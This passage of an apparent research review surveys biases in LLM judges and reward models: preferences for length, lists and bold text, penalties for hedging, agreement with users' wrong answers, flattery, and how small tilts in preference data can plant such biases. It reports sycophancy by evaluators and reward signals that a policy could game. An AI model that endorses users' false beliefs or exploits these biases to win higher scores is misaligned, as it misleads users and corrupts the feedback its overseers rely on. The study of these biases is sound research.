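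| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | +0.68 |

The correlations on natural pairs do not show the differences that appear when content is held roughly constant. Claude is the judge most inclined to choose the shorter version, yet it has the highest correlation of the five. The work of Norman and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that length bias has disappeared from current judges.

Padding tests suggest that length bias has shrunk in some LLM judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a fixed string of harmless filler to answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is better and the other often has superficial appeal. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with four successive MiniMax models. Measured verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

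Adding a fixed string to an answer is a cleaner test than rewriting it, because the string can't add facts or improve the prose. But the smallest Qwen3 model chose the better answer on LLMBar only 46% of the time, so its verdicts were easy to disturb. The MiniMax judges changed between 12% and 15% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and a verbosity figure of 0.13 may partly reflect the same instability.

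Yang and colleagues report that stronger judges tend to be less biased, but are still biased. Soumik found a possible exception: Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher length score than the smaller and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, although with 50 pairs the difference could be due to chance.

### Lists, bold text and Markdown

A judge's preferences for length and formatting can differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge least inclined to choose expanded answers, but it strongly preferred Markdown, the notation that chat models use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Soumik gave five judges pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. All five preferred Markdown, four of them strongly, while GPT-4o scored only +0.10.

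In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested individual formatting features on a mix of evaluators. They collected responses from seven open chat models, selected those that contained a given feature, and removed it to create a second version. Using 200 pairs for each feature, they counted how often an evaluator preferred the version with the feature, treating a tie as half a win.

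| Evaluator | Kind | Prefers the list | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise model, Llama 3 8B | compares two responses | 93.5% | 97% |
| Skywork-Critic, Llama 3.1 8B | writes a critique and a verdict | 88.75% | 99.25% |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | reward model | 84% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 75.75% | 89.5% |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | reward model | 68.5% | 95.5% |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | reward model | 50.5% | 98% |
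| Zephyr, Mistral 7B | chat model used as a reward model | 50% | 37.5% |

With 200 pairs, a result between about 43% and 57% is consistent with no preference. Five of the seven evaluators favoured lists and two were neutral. Bold text had a stronger effect than lists on five evaluators and a weaker effect on OffsetBias, while Zephyr leaned against bold text.

Five of the seven models are built on Llama 3 or 3.1 8B, so the seven are not fully independent. However, GPT-4 Turbo, which comes from a different developer, also favours lists, and the judges in Soumik's test came from four developers. The evidence for a shared preference is stronger for lists than for length, where the sign of the effect varies by evaluator in both the padding tests and the within-prompt correlations.

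A reward model can respond differently to bold text and lists. ArmoRM chose bold text in 98% of pairs and had no preference for lists. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove several other biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists, at 84% against 68.5%. A measurement of "Markdown preference" combines these effects, so two judges with the same score could be responding to different parts of the formatting.

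Deleting list markers without rewriting the text may also exaggerate the list effect. Bullet points are often fragments, which can read badly as prose, so an evaluator that rejects the unmarked version might be penalising bad prose rather than favouring lists. The double rewrites used by Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this problem, and their four reward models still preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs.

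Zhang and colleagues also found individual cases in which GPT-4 preferred a weaker answer with bold text to a better one without it. They don't report how often this happened.

### How much people like lists

Whether these preferences count as biases depends on what people prefer, and the available human figures differ widely. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased rate because the two versions have the same content. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human votes as the baseline, and their raters chose the structured version in roughly nine pairs out of ten, about as often as the reward models did. In Soumik's check of 30 pairs, two annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

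For most of the evaluators in the table above, the choice of human baseline determines whether they favour lists too much. Against a human rate of 57%, all five evaluators that favour lists do so more than people do. Against a rate of 90%, only the pairwise model exceeds the human level, by a margin that could be noise, and GPT-4 Turbo favours lists less than people do.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Soumik's figure covers Markdown in general, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues changed list structure in answers to one-sentence questions, many of which may have suited a list, such as questions about the benefits of exercise. Soumik's sample is also only 30 pairs, so its 57% rate has a margin of error of about 18 points. This puts the judge at 73% within range of the human figure, but not the judge at 97%. A rate of 90% is also outside the margin, so the two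 studies probably measured different preferences.

People voting on ordinary answers also lean towards lists, but less strongly. In nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 38.8% of the preferred responses contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the others. The association was somewhat stronger when GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, where the figures were 61.7% and 50.0%. The answers GPT-4 preferred were also 36% longer than those it rejected, compared with 20% for the human votes.

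The two sets contain different answers, so the gap between GPT-4 and people is only approximate. GPT-4's preference for longer answers also varies. In the UltraFeedback dataset, where it graded helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, its preferred answers were only 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading specific qualities reduces the influence of format, though that dataset also contained different responses.

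Bharadwaj and colleagues report a miscalibration of about 15% for list structure, the lowest of their five features, and 12.6% in a later part of the same study. Most of this agreement arises because the reward models and the raters both nearly always choose the list, so it is weak evidence that the models predict when people want one. If each group independently picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 ≈ 19% of pairs, which is only a little higher than the observed figure. For a feature that both groups choose about half the time, independent choices would produce a miscalibration of 50%. This is why length can have a much lower skew than structure but a much higher miscalibration.

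The pairs in which people preferred prose are more revealing. If people and reward models prefer lists at the same overall rate, their disagreements must split evenly between the two directions. A miscalibration of 12.6% then means that in 6.3% of all pairs, people preferred prose and the reward model chose the list. People preferred prose in only about 10.5% of pairs, so the reward models got around 60% of those wrong, or about 70% if the miscalibration is 15%. This would be a real bias towards lists, hidden in the overall rates because people usually preferred lists for these questions. But the estimate is based on only about ten pairs, and a sound one would need a set of questions that people prefer to have answered in prose.

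## Confident tone, flattery and agreement

Besides length and formatting, evaluators may reward how sure an answer sounds and how it treats the person who asked. Suppose a user writes that thunder arrives late because clouds muffle it at first, and asks whether this is right. A writer who wanted a higher score could alter the reply in four ways:

- Assertive tone: write "it is beyond doubt that" where a cautious writer would put "I think".
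- Stated confidence: add "confidence: high" at the end.
- Praise: call the question perceptive.
- Endorsement: tell the user that the clouds are indeed the reason.

Tone, a confidence label and praise are surface features because they can be changed without altering the explanation of thunder. Endorsing a wrong explanation makes the reply itself wrong, so an evaluator that prefers that reply has put agreement above accuracy.

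Researchers often group some of these traits together as "sycophancy". Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, define it as a preference for responses that agree with or flatter the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for endorsing a user's false belief. The rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues give as an example of sycophancy opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then calls the question insightful. An evaluator that prefers this rewrite could be responding to the praise, the agreement or the enthusiasm.

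There is good evidence that language models represent praise and agreement separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) wrote simple arithmetic and factual prompts in which the user's claim was right or wrong and the response did or didn't contain praise. They averaged a model's internal activations with and without each behaviour and treated the difference as that behaviour's direction. In the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a right claim and agreeing with a wrong one had a cosine similarity of about 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Adding one direction to the activations while the model generated text increased that behaviour and left the others nearly unchanged.

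The experiment tested chat models writing answers and included no evaluators. But developers build reward models from language models of this kind, so a reward model that overrates praise doesn't necessarily overrate agreement too.

### Hedged answers and direct ones

Hedging is useful when it tracks the truth. A reader who sees "I'm not entirely sure" may check a wrong answer before relying on it, whereas the same words in front of a correct answer only cause needless doubt. Fein and colleagues turn this into an ordering that a reward model should follow if it is capable of the task:

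r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

The test used multiple-choice questions from four collections: school maths (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench). The direct version of each answer read "The answer is", followed by an option. The hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The same five reward models that had scored the padded maths solutions scored these answers.

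All five tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, contrary to the ordering. They also often chose a direct wrong answer over a hedged correct one, so hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table gives ranges across the four collections.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong to direct wrong | Prefers hedged correct to direct wrong | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
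|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9% | 32.0–46.0% | 9.4 points |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 5.6–62.6% | 35.1–77.7% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7–10.0% | 26.5–66.8% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3–23.9% | 46.7–62.8% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 24.4–31.7% | 30.6 points |

In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, the model preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged correct one more often than the reverse. The smallest Skywork model chose the hedged correct answer only 28% of the time on average, well below the 50% expected by chance. Hedging reduced DeBERTa's accuracy the least, but its figures imply that it was right only about half the time even without hedging.

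A preference for direct wording could be defensible if the evaluator rates the answer as likely to be right. Let p be the probability it assigns to the answer being right, and suppose that hedging makes a right answer less useful to the reader by a and reduces the harm of a wrong one by b. Direct wording is then better on average when p > b/(a + b), or p > 1/2 if a and b are equal. A reward model that ranks a wrong answer above the correct one presumably gives the correct one less than even odds, so with a and b equal it should score the correct answer higher when it is hedged. The three Skywork models still scored the direct version of the correct answer higher in 79% to 100% of such cases. They seem to penalize hedged wording regardless of how likely they rate the answer to be right.

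The clearest exception is the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, where it preferred hedged wrong answers to direct ones 62.6% of the time. It preferred the direct wording of the correct answer in 84.6% of cases when it had ranked the answers correctly, but in 23.5% when it had ranked them wrongly. This roughly matches the ordering, but the same model mostly penalised hedging on the other three collections.

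Every hedge in this test used the same first-person sentence, which added seven words. Four of the five models scored padded maths solutions lower, so some of the penalty may come from the added words rather than the uncertainty. A check on ordinary responses suggests that uncertainty itself matters. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in each model's activations that separates the two phrasings, removed it, and looked at the RewardBench 2 items on which the model's choice then changed. GPT-5.1 rated each response's uncertainty on a ten-point scale, and the newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

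The experiment included no human votes, so it can't show how many people also dislike hedged wrong answers. But choosing a wrong answer over a correct one because of a few cautious words is a mistake, regardless of what readers prefer.

This bias against hedging doesn't necessarily make a policy overconfident. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against the Skywork Llama reward model, the policy's expressed confidence didn't change until they added a length penalty.

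### Stated confidence levels

A label such as "confidence: high" states a level of certainty explicitly. The idea of testing reward models with such labels comes from Leng and colleagues (2025), who appended ratings from 0 to 10 to responses. Fein and colleagues used low, medium and high instead, because some reward models favour particular numbers.

For each question, they checked whether the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added each of the three labels to the correct answer and noted which version scored best. If a reward model's preference for confidence depended on whether it could identify the correct answer, the high label would score best on the questions it got right and a lower label would score best on the rest.

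The rank correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.350 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.271 for the Allen Institute's model, 0.182 for the larger Skywork Qwen model, 0.068 for the smaller one, and 0.001 for DeBERTa. A preference for a confident label is therefore weak evidence, at best, that the reward model has the answer right.

A low correlation doesn't show which label a reward model favors. A model that always gave "high" the top score would show no correlation, and neither would one that scored labels at random. DeBERTa's scores may well be random, since it does little better than chance on these questions. The larger Qwen model probably favors one label in general, because its correlation doubled to 0.386 once the researchers removed the internal directions associated with the labels. All five models are poorly calibrated on this test, but the correlations alone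 don't establish a shared preference for high confidence.

### Assertive wording and LLM judges

LLM judges seem much harder to mislead with tone. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the correct and wrong answers to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama added phrases such as "It is definitively established that" to the wrong answers and phrases such as "It is possible that" to the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B 92.8%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

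Tone can therefore account for wrong verdicts on at most 1% to 8% of these items. The true share may be smaller, because the test had no unaltered baseline and the judges would have got some of the questions wrong anyway. The test also changes both answers at once, so it can't separate a preference for assertive wording from a dislike of hedging.

In a parallel test, the same team added invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers from TruthfulQA and left the correct answers plain. Claude's accuracy was 78.8%, gpt-oss-120b's was 71.2% and Gemma's was 51.0%. Judges that were not swayed by a confident tone often chose these wrong answers, so it is unlikely that the questions were too easy for any cue to matter.

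The contrast with the reward models is large, but the experiments differ in more than the type of evaluator. The judges are mostly bigger models, they can reason before they choose, and they can probably answer many TruthfulQA questions correctly because the questions have been public for years. The reward models did worst with hedging on maths questions, where they had to identify a correct result from a one-line answer. Tone should influence an evaluator most when it can't reliably identify the correct answer, so a fairer comparison would use questions that the judges get right only some of the time.

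Current judges also react to emotional tone. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two from 2024 on answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The newer judges had almost stopped reacting to the order of the answers, but they reacted to emotional tone at least as strongly as the older ones. Both original answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence. An emotional rewrite can make a clear answer less clear, so the judges may sometimes have been right to change their verdicts.

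### Siding with the user

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues reported that preference models often scored a response that agreed with the user above a correct one. Fein and colleagues repeated the test on newer reward models, but kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when given no hint. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt, in the form "I think the answer is" followed by an option.

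The filter matters because a reward model may favor a user's wrong answer when it can't identify the right one, and relying on the user is reasonable in that case. Once those questions are removed, whenever the model favors a wrong suggestion, it had previously ranked the correct answer first. Zhou and colleagues similarly count a bias in their benchmark only on items that the evaluator judged correctly before any alteration.

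| Reward model | Endorses the user's wrong answer | Endorses the user's right answer | Lean towards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | +23.5 points |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | +57.9 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | +27.1 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | +20.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | +19.6 points |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the column for endorsing wrong answers and 100% in the other, but either score means little alone. A model that contradicted every user would also endorse no wrong answers, and one that agreed with every user would also score 100% in the other column.

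The last column is the sum of the two rates minus 100, which equals the rate of wrongly agreeing minus the rate of wrongly disagreeing. A model would score zero if it ignored the user, or if the extra sentence merely confused it and produced both kinds of error equally often. All five models score well above zero, so they share a bias towards agreeing with the user.

The rate at which a model accepts right answers from the user can mislead on its own. The Allen Institute's model and the larger Qwen model have similar rates, 99.6% and 95.9%, but the Allen Institute's model also accepts more than half of the wrong answers. DeBERTa endorses the user's suggestion about 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, even though it had picked the correct answer to every one of these questions without help.

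The rates also depend heavily on the questions. The Allen Institute's model endorsed the user's wrong answer 75.6% of the time on maths and 26.5% on PlausibleQA. The Skywork Llama model did so 51.0% and 11.7% of the time on the same two collections. A ranking of reward models by sycophancy could therefore change with the choice of benchmark, although none of the five fell below 11% on any collection.

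Some willingness to agree is useful. When the Allen Institute's model first got a question wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the collection. For the Skywork Llama model, the range was 27% to 50%. A reward model trained to ignore users' suggestions would lose these corrections. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement with wrong suggestions directly, agreement with correct ones often fell too.

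*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes that language models agree with users because they treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight, rather than to please the user. The models also revise their answers towards positions attributed to other sources, and when the user and an outside source back different wrong answers, they side with the outside source more often. The experiments tested models that write answers, and reward models may behave differently. Attributing the same wrong suggestion to a textbook or a stranger in Fein and colleagues' prompts would show whether reward models defer to users in particular or to any stated opinion.

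### Opinions put to current judges

Tests of current LLM judges differ slightly in that they mostly measure whether an opinion about the verdict changes it. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to the reward-model test. In their example, the user says they believe 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and one response corrects the mistake while the other says "You are absolutely correct". They applied this and eleven other manipulations to eleven generative judges and seven reward models, and found substantial biases in both kinds of evaluator that varied greatly from model to model. Because their category covers flattery as well as agreement, a high score on it wouldn't show which of the two influenced the evaluator.

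Telling the newest judges that most people prefer a response has little effect on their verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that 60% to 90% of people believed the worse response was better. They counted a judge as biased only if the note clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. None of the five judges from 2026 met that standard, although Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100.

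Challenging a judge after it has answered influences its verdict more. For *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine judges for verdicts on questions such as whether a text was toxic or written by AI. They then replied with one of four scripted challenges, which were mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to an expert, or a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. On average, a single challenge changed 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, 9% of Grok 4.1's, 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 32% of GPT-5's. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, so the challenge itself had little effect on Gemini and Grok.

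These rates overstate those on a typical workload, because the researchers selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. They also left reasoning off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and on for Gemini. Reasoning can't fully explain the gap, since the version of Grok that flipped 9% of its verdicts also ran without it.

The changed verdicts moved away from the correct label far more often than towards it. Random flipping could also produce an imbalance like this, because a judge that starts out right on 70% of yes-or-no items would turn 70% of its random flips into errors. The imbalance shows that giving in to pressure is harmful on average, but not that judges give in more readily when they are right.

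A judge can check the facts for itself and still defer to someone who has them wrong. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that used software tools to inspect the result of a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly. It failed the run anyway, with a score of 0.70, because of a false note from a supposed expert. Without the note, the same judge gave a score of 0.99. This is a single example, and the opinion came from a third party.

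None of these results shows whether a judge would prefer a response that endorses a user's mistake or one that corrects it. A judge could keep its verdict when someone disputes it and still prefer answers that agree with the user.

### Flattery

The difference between judges and reward models is reversed for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions in which the user gives an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question, they used double rewriting to produce two responses, one more flattering than the other. The three LLM judges preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The four reward models stayed close to the human rate.

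A difference of 25 points or more is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100. It also means the judges must have disagreed with people on at least 25% of pairs. The judges came from three developers, so this is a shared bias.

The reward models' overall rate overstates how well they performed. Their miscalibration of 40.6% is not far below the 50% that independent choices would produce, so their choices only weakly tracked when people would welcome flattery. All four also learned from the same preference data, and reward models trained on choices by annotators who enjoy flattery might favor it more.

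The rewrites contain both praise and agreement, so the judges could be responding to either. Testing one rewrite that only praises the user and another that only agrees would show which they prefer. The human baseline is ambiguous for the same reason, since raters who disliked gushing praise but liked agreement could also have ended up near 50%.

Praise is also hard to score because the right amount depends on who receives it. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum may deserve warm encouragement, whereas an engineer who does the same doesn't. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, estimate how much praise an exchange warrants from the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect of that user. They count as excessive only the praise above that level:

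excess = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise)

They define praise as a positive evaluation of the user's qualities, performance or work. "I understand why you feel that way" isn't praise, because it accepts a feeling without evaluating the user.

The team tested which methods could pick out the responses that human annotators had marked as excessive. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen excessive response above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own metric reached 0.919 and a plain GPT-5.4 judge reached 0.700. Part of that gap arises because the team tuned the metric on labels from the same annotators. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses independently agreed with those annotators only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so,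 a judge at 0.700 often misses what the annotators found excessive, which would make it a poor guard against flattery even if it did not favour flattery.

Excessive praise appeared mainly where answers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 41.9% of responses to users' moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. GPT-5.4 produced it in 53.9% of responses to moral reasoning. These figures are for models writing responses, but they suggest a gap in the tests of evaluators. The hedging and agreement experiments use questions with one correct option so that the researchers know who is right. An evaluator could do well on those questions and still overrate praise in conversations about ethics, art or personal plans.

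### Which of the four recurs most consistently

A preference for an assertive tone is the best-supported bias among reward models. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question collection, the direct wrong answer scored higher than the hedged wrong one more often than not. The pattern holds across developers and base models. The next best-supported bias is siding with the user. All five models show it, but its size varies from about 20 to 58 points, and how often they wrongly agree depends heavily on the questions.

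That ranking doesn't carry over to LLM judges. Confident wording rarely misled the three judges that Yin and colleagues tested. The clearest bias in LLM judges is toward a mixture of praise and agreement, which the reward models preferred about as often as humans did. Reward models are badly calibrated on stated confidence, but the evidence doesn't show whether most of them favor high or low confidence. So reward models share a dislike of hedging, but no experiment has yet established any of the four traits, taken separately, as a bias common to reward models and LLM judges.

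## How preference data gives different models the same biases

Three of the five reward models that penalised hedging came from the same training pipeline, and the four that favoured jargon more than people do were trained on the same dataset. Shared training data could explain why the models in each group have the same bias. Even when labels favour a feature only slightly, a reward model trained on them can choose responses with that feature nearly every time.

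### From a tilt in the labels to a weight in the model

Take pairs in which one response has a list and the other doesn't, and suppose labellers chose the list in a share q of them. The labels are tilted if q differs from 50%. Imagine a reward model that can detect only lists and adds w to the score of any response that has one. Its average loss is

L(w) = −q log σ(w) − (1 − q) log σ(−w)

The slope of this curve is σ(w) − q. At w = 0 the slope is 0.5 − q, which is negative whenever labellers chose the list more than half the time, so training raises w. It stops when σ(w) = q, which gives

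w = log(q / (1 − q))

If labellers chose the list 65.5% of the time, w is 0.64. It falls to 0.18 if they chose the list 54.4% of the time, and is zero only if they chose it exactly half the time.

In this calculation, the loss has a single minimum whose sign depends only on q, not on the base model, so any two networks that can detect lists will learn the same sign from the same labels.

Real reward models use many features, and a feature such as list formatting gets weight only if it helps predict the label beyond what the other features predict. The base model therefore has some influence over which features get weight. Suppose labellers choose longer answers 60% of the time, but only because the better answers tend to be longer. A network will use length as a substitute if it can't recognise the better answers, but otherwise length won't improve its predictions. Collecting more data of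 the same kind may not fix this. Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions fit the same preference data whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

A small weight can give a reward model a skew far above the rate at which labellers choose the list, even if the model predicts that rate exactly. In a perfect counterfactual pair, the two versions differ only in the list. A reward model with w = 0.64 therefore scores the list version higher every time, although it predicts that labellers would choose it only 65.5% of the time. Real rewrites also differ in other ways. If these differences vary the score gap with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the list version scores higher in 90% of pairs.

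### Comparing tilts with preferences

Zhang and colleagues counted formatting features in several preference datasets and tested models trained on two of them. FsfairX was trained on the RLHFlow mixture of 700,000 pairs, and Zephyr on a version of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The data columns below, calculated from their counts, show how often a response with the feature was preferred in its pair. The other columns show how often each model preferred the version with the feature in 200 controlled pairs.

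| Feature | RLHFlow data | FsfairX | UltraFeedback data | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 58% | 68.5% | 55% | 50% |
| Bold text | 58% | 95.5% | 55% | 37.5% |
| Link | 53% | 64.5% | 58% | 58% |
| Affirmative tone | 52% | 59.5% | 48% | 21% |
| Exclamation mark | 49% | 28.5% | 48% | 72% |
| Emoji | 45% | 15% | 52% | 26.5% |

FsfairX's preferences run in the same direction as those in its preference data on all six features, but are always further from 50%. It prefers responses without exclamation marks, for example, though the data showed a difference of only half a percentage point, with exclamation marks in 15.4% of preferred responses and 15.9% of rejected ones.

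Zephyr's biases match its training data much less well. Only its preferences for links and against an affirmative tone go in the same direction as the tilt in the data. Zhang and colleagues describe its preference for exclamation marks as consistent with the training data, but in their counts these marks are slightly rarer in preferred responses. Zephyr is a chat model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its score for a response is the amount by which training raised that response's probability. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, so a tilt in the data should affect this score too. The mismatch shows that the tilt of a single feature doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn.

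### The tilt in the Skywork data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork data, on which all four of their reward models had trained. Labellers chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The preference for jargon may be close to zero, because only pairs that differ in jargon count towards that figure. If there were 500 such pairs, the margin of error would be 4.4 points.

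ArmoRM still produced about 71% of these labels in v0.2, the version used. Liu and colleagues made v0.2 by removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark RewardBench, all from a subset that ArmoRM had labelled. Only about 9% of the labels come from people's ratings of how helpful a response is. Nearly half of the pairs listed as human-labelled come from a safety dataset, where the developers applied a rule that ranks refusals higher for harmful prompts and compliance higher for harmless ones.

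ArmoRM's preferences don't obviously explain the tilt towards lists, since it was neutral on lists in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The tilt may come from the other labellers, or from something that often accompanies lists, such as bold text, which ArmoRM strongly favours. The four reward models trained mainly on ArmoRM's labels still strongly preferred structure in the counterfactual pairs. They may have learned a preference that ArmoRM lacks, but the two tests used different pairs. Running ArmoRM on the counterfactual pairs would show whether it has the same preference.

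### Whether training amplifies the tilt

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their training data. They measured the difference in a feature within each counterfactual pair and correlated it with the choices of human raters and reward models. Averaged over five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models, so the models tended to favour features that people mildly disliked.

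This comparison shows that the reward models' choices differ from people's, but not that the models amplify a bias in their training labels, because the raters who judged the counterfactual pairs didn't label the training data. A test of amplification would compare the models' choices with the training labels on the same kind of pairs. The two correlations are also hard to compare, because noise in the raters' votes pulls their correlation towards zero, whereas a reward model scores a given response the same way every time.

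The results for jargon and structure show why the choice of comparison matters:

| Feature | Training labels | Reward models, counterfactual pairs | Human raters, counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | about 90% |

The reward models chose jargon slightly less often than it was chosen in the training labels. They look biased because the new raters disliked jargon far more than the labels would suggest. The models preferred structure much more strongly than the labels would suggest, but so did the raters, who had never seen the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses.

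Vagueness is a better candidate for amplification. It correlated about as strongly with the training labels as with the new raters' choices, yet the reward models preferred vague responses much more often than the raters did. Something besides the correlation in the labels must have contributed, perhaps another feature that correlates with vagueness or a bias already in the base model.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, describe a process that could cause amplification. They trained reward models from one base, Llama 3.2 1B, on two sets of human preferences called PRISM and Community. For each set, they trained on 25 different subsets, arranged so that every pair appeared in 20 and was missing from five. Their measure of memorisation is the difference this makes to the model's probability of agreeing with the human choice:

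memorisation = E[P(agrees) | pair in training] − E[P(agrees) | pair held out]

The reward models tended to rely heavily on memorisation for pairs in which people had preferred the shorter or simpler response. They could learn these exceptions individually, but they still favoured the longer response on unseen pairs.

In the one-feature calculation, each exception (a preferred response without a list) lowers the weight w. A large network that memorises its exceptions doesn't have to lower w to fit them, so it could end up with a stronger general preference than the labels warrant. The results of Verhoeven and colleagues fit this account but don't test it, because they only show associations between features and memorisation and don't compare the strength of the preference for length with how strongly the labels favour it.

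### Adding a few biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of data directly by adding biased pairs to a training set. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted every example containing the feature being tested, and trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on the rest. They then repeated the training with a few extra pairs in which the preferred response had the feature and the rejected one was the same text without it.

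| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points, and adding ten times as many pairs raised it by only another eight. Bold text needed more examples, but at 0.70% it had a larger effect than lists.

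These percentages make the intervention look weaker than it was. The researchers had deleted all other examples with lists, so all the remaining evidence about lists favoured using them. With q = 1, log(q / (1 − q)) has no finite value, and w keeps growing as long as training continues. In ordinary data, thousands of pairs in which labellers rejected the list would counteract 100 in which they preferred it. The test pairs also came from the same procedure as the added ones, so the reward model had already been trained on very similar comparisons.

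The experiment shows that a bias can come from data alone, since the base model and training recipe stayed the same. It also suggests that rare features are especially prone to such biases. Only about half a percent of responses in the RLHFlow data contain emojis, so a small number of pairs determines what a reward model learns about them.

### Annotators with similar tastes

Datasets collected separately can have the same biases if their annotators like the same things. Zhang and colleagues compared four preference datasets: one labelled by public votes, two by GPT-4 and one by a mixture of labellers. In all four, the preferred responses were longer on average and more often contained lists and bold text. But emojis and exclamation marks were more common in preferred responses in some datasets and in rejected responses in others.

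*Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted linear models to two collections of human preferences: HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, and SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. In HH-RLHF, responses with clear, distinct sections had one of the largest positive weights, 0.206. In SHP, longer and more detailed responses had a weight of 0.170, and responses with minimal detail had −0.172. Two unrelated groups of people therefore had similar tastes. But the largest weight listed for SHP, 0.217, was for conveying surprise, which may reflect what does well on Reddit.

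A dataset's biases also depend on which responses the annotators could choose from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If all the responses to each prompt are formatted the same way, the labels can't show a preference for any format, whatever the annotators like. Movva and colleagues also found that some preferences conflict between datasets. Similar tastes among annotators could therefore explain why reward models share a preference for length or structure, but not every bias they share.

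### Datasets merged under new names

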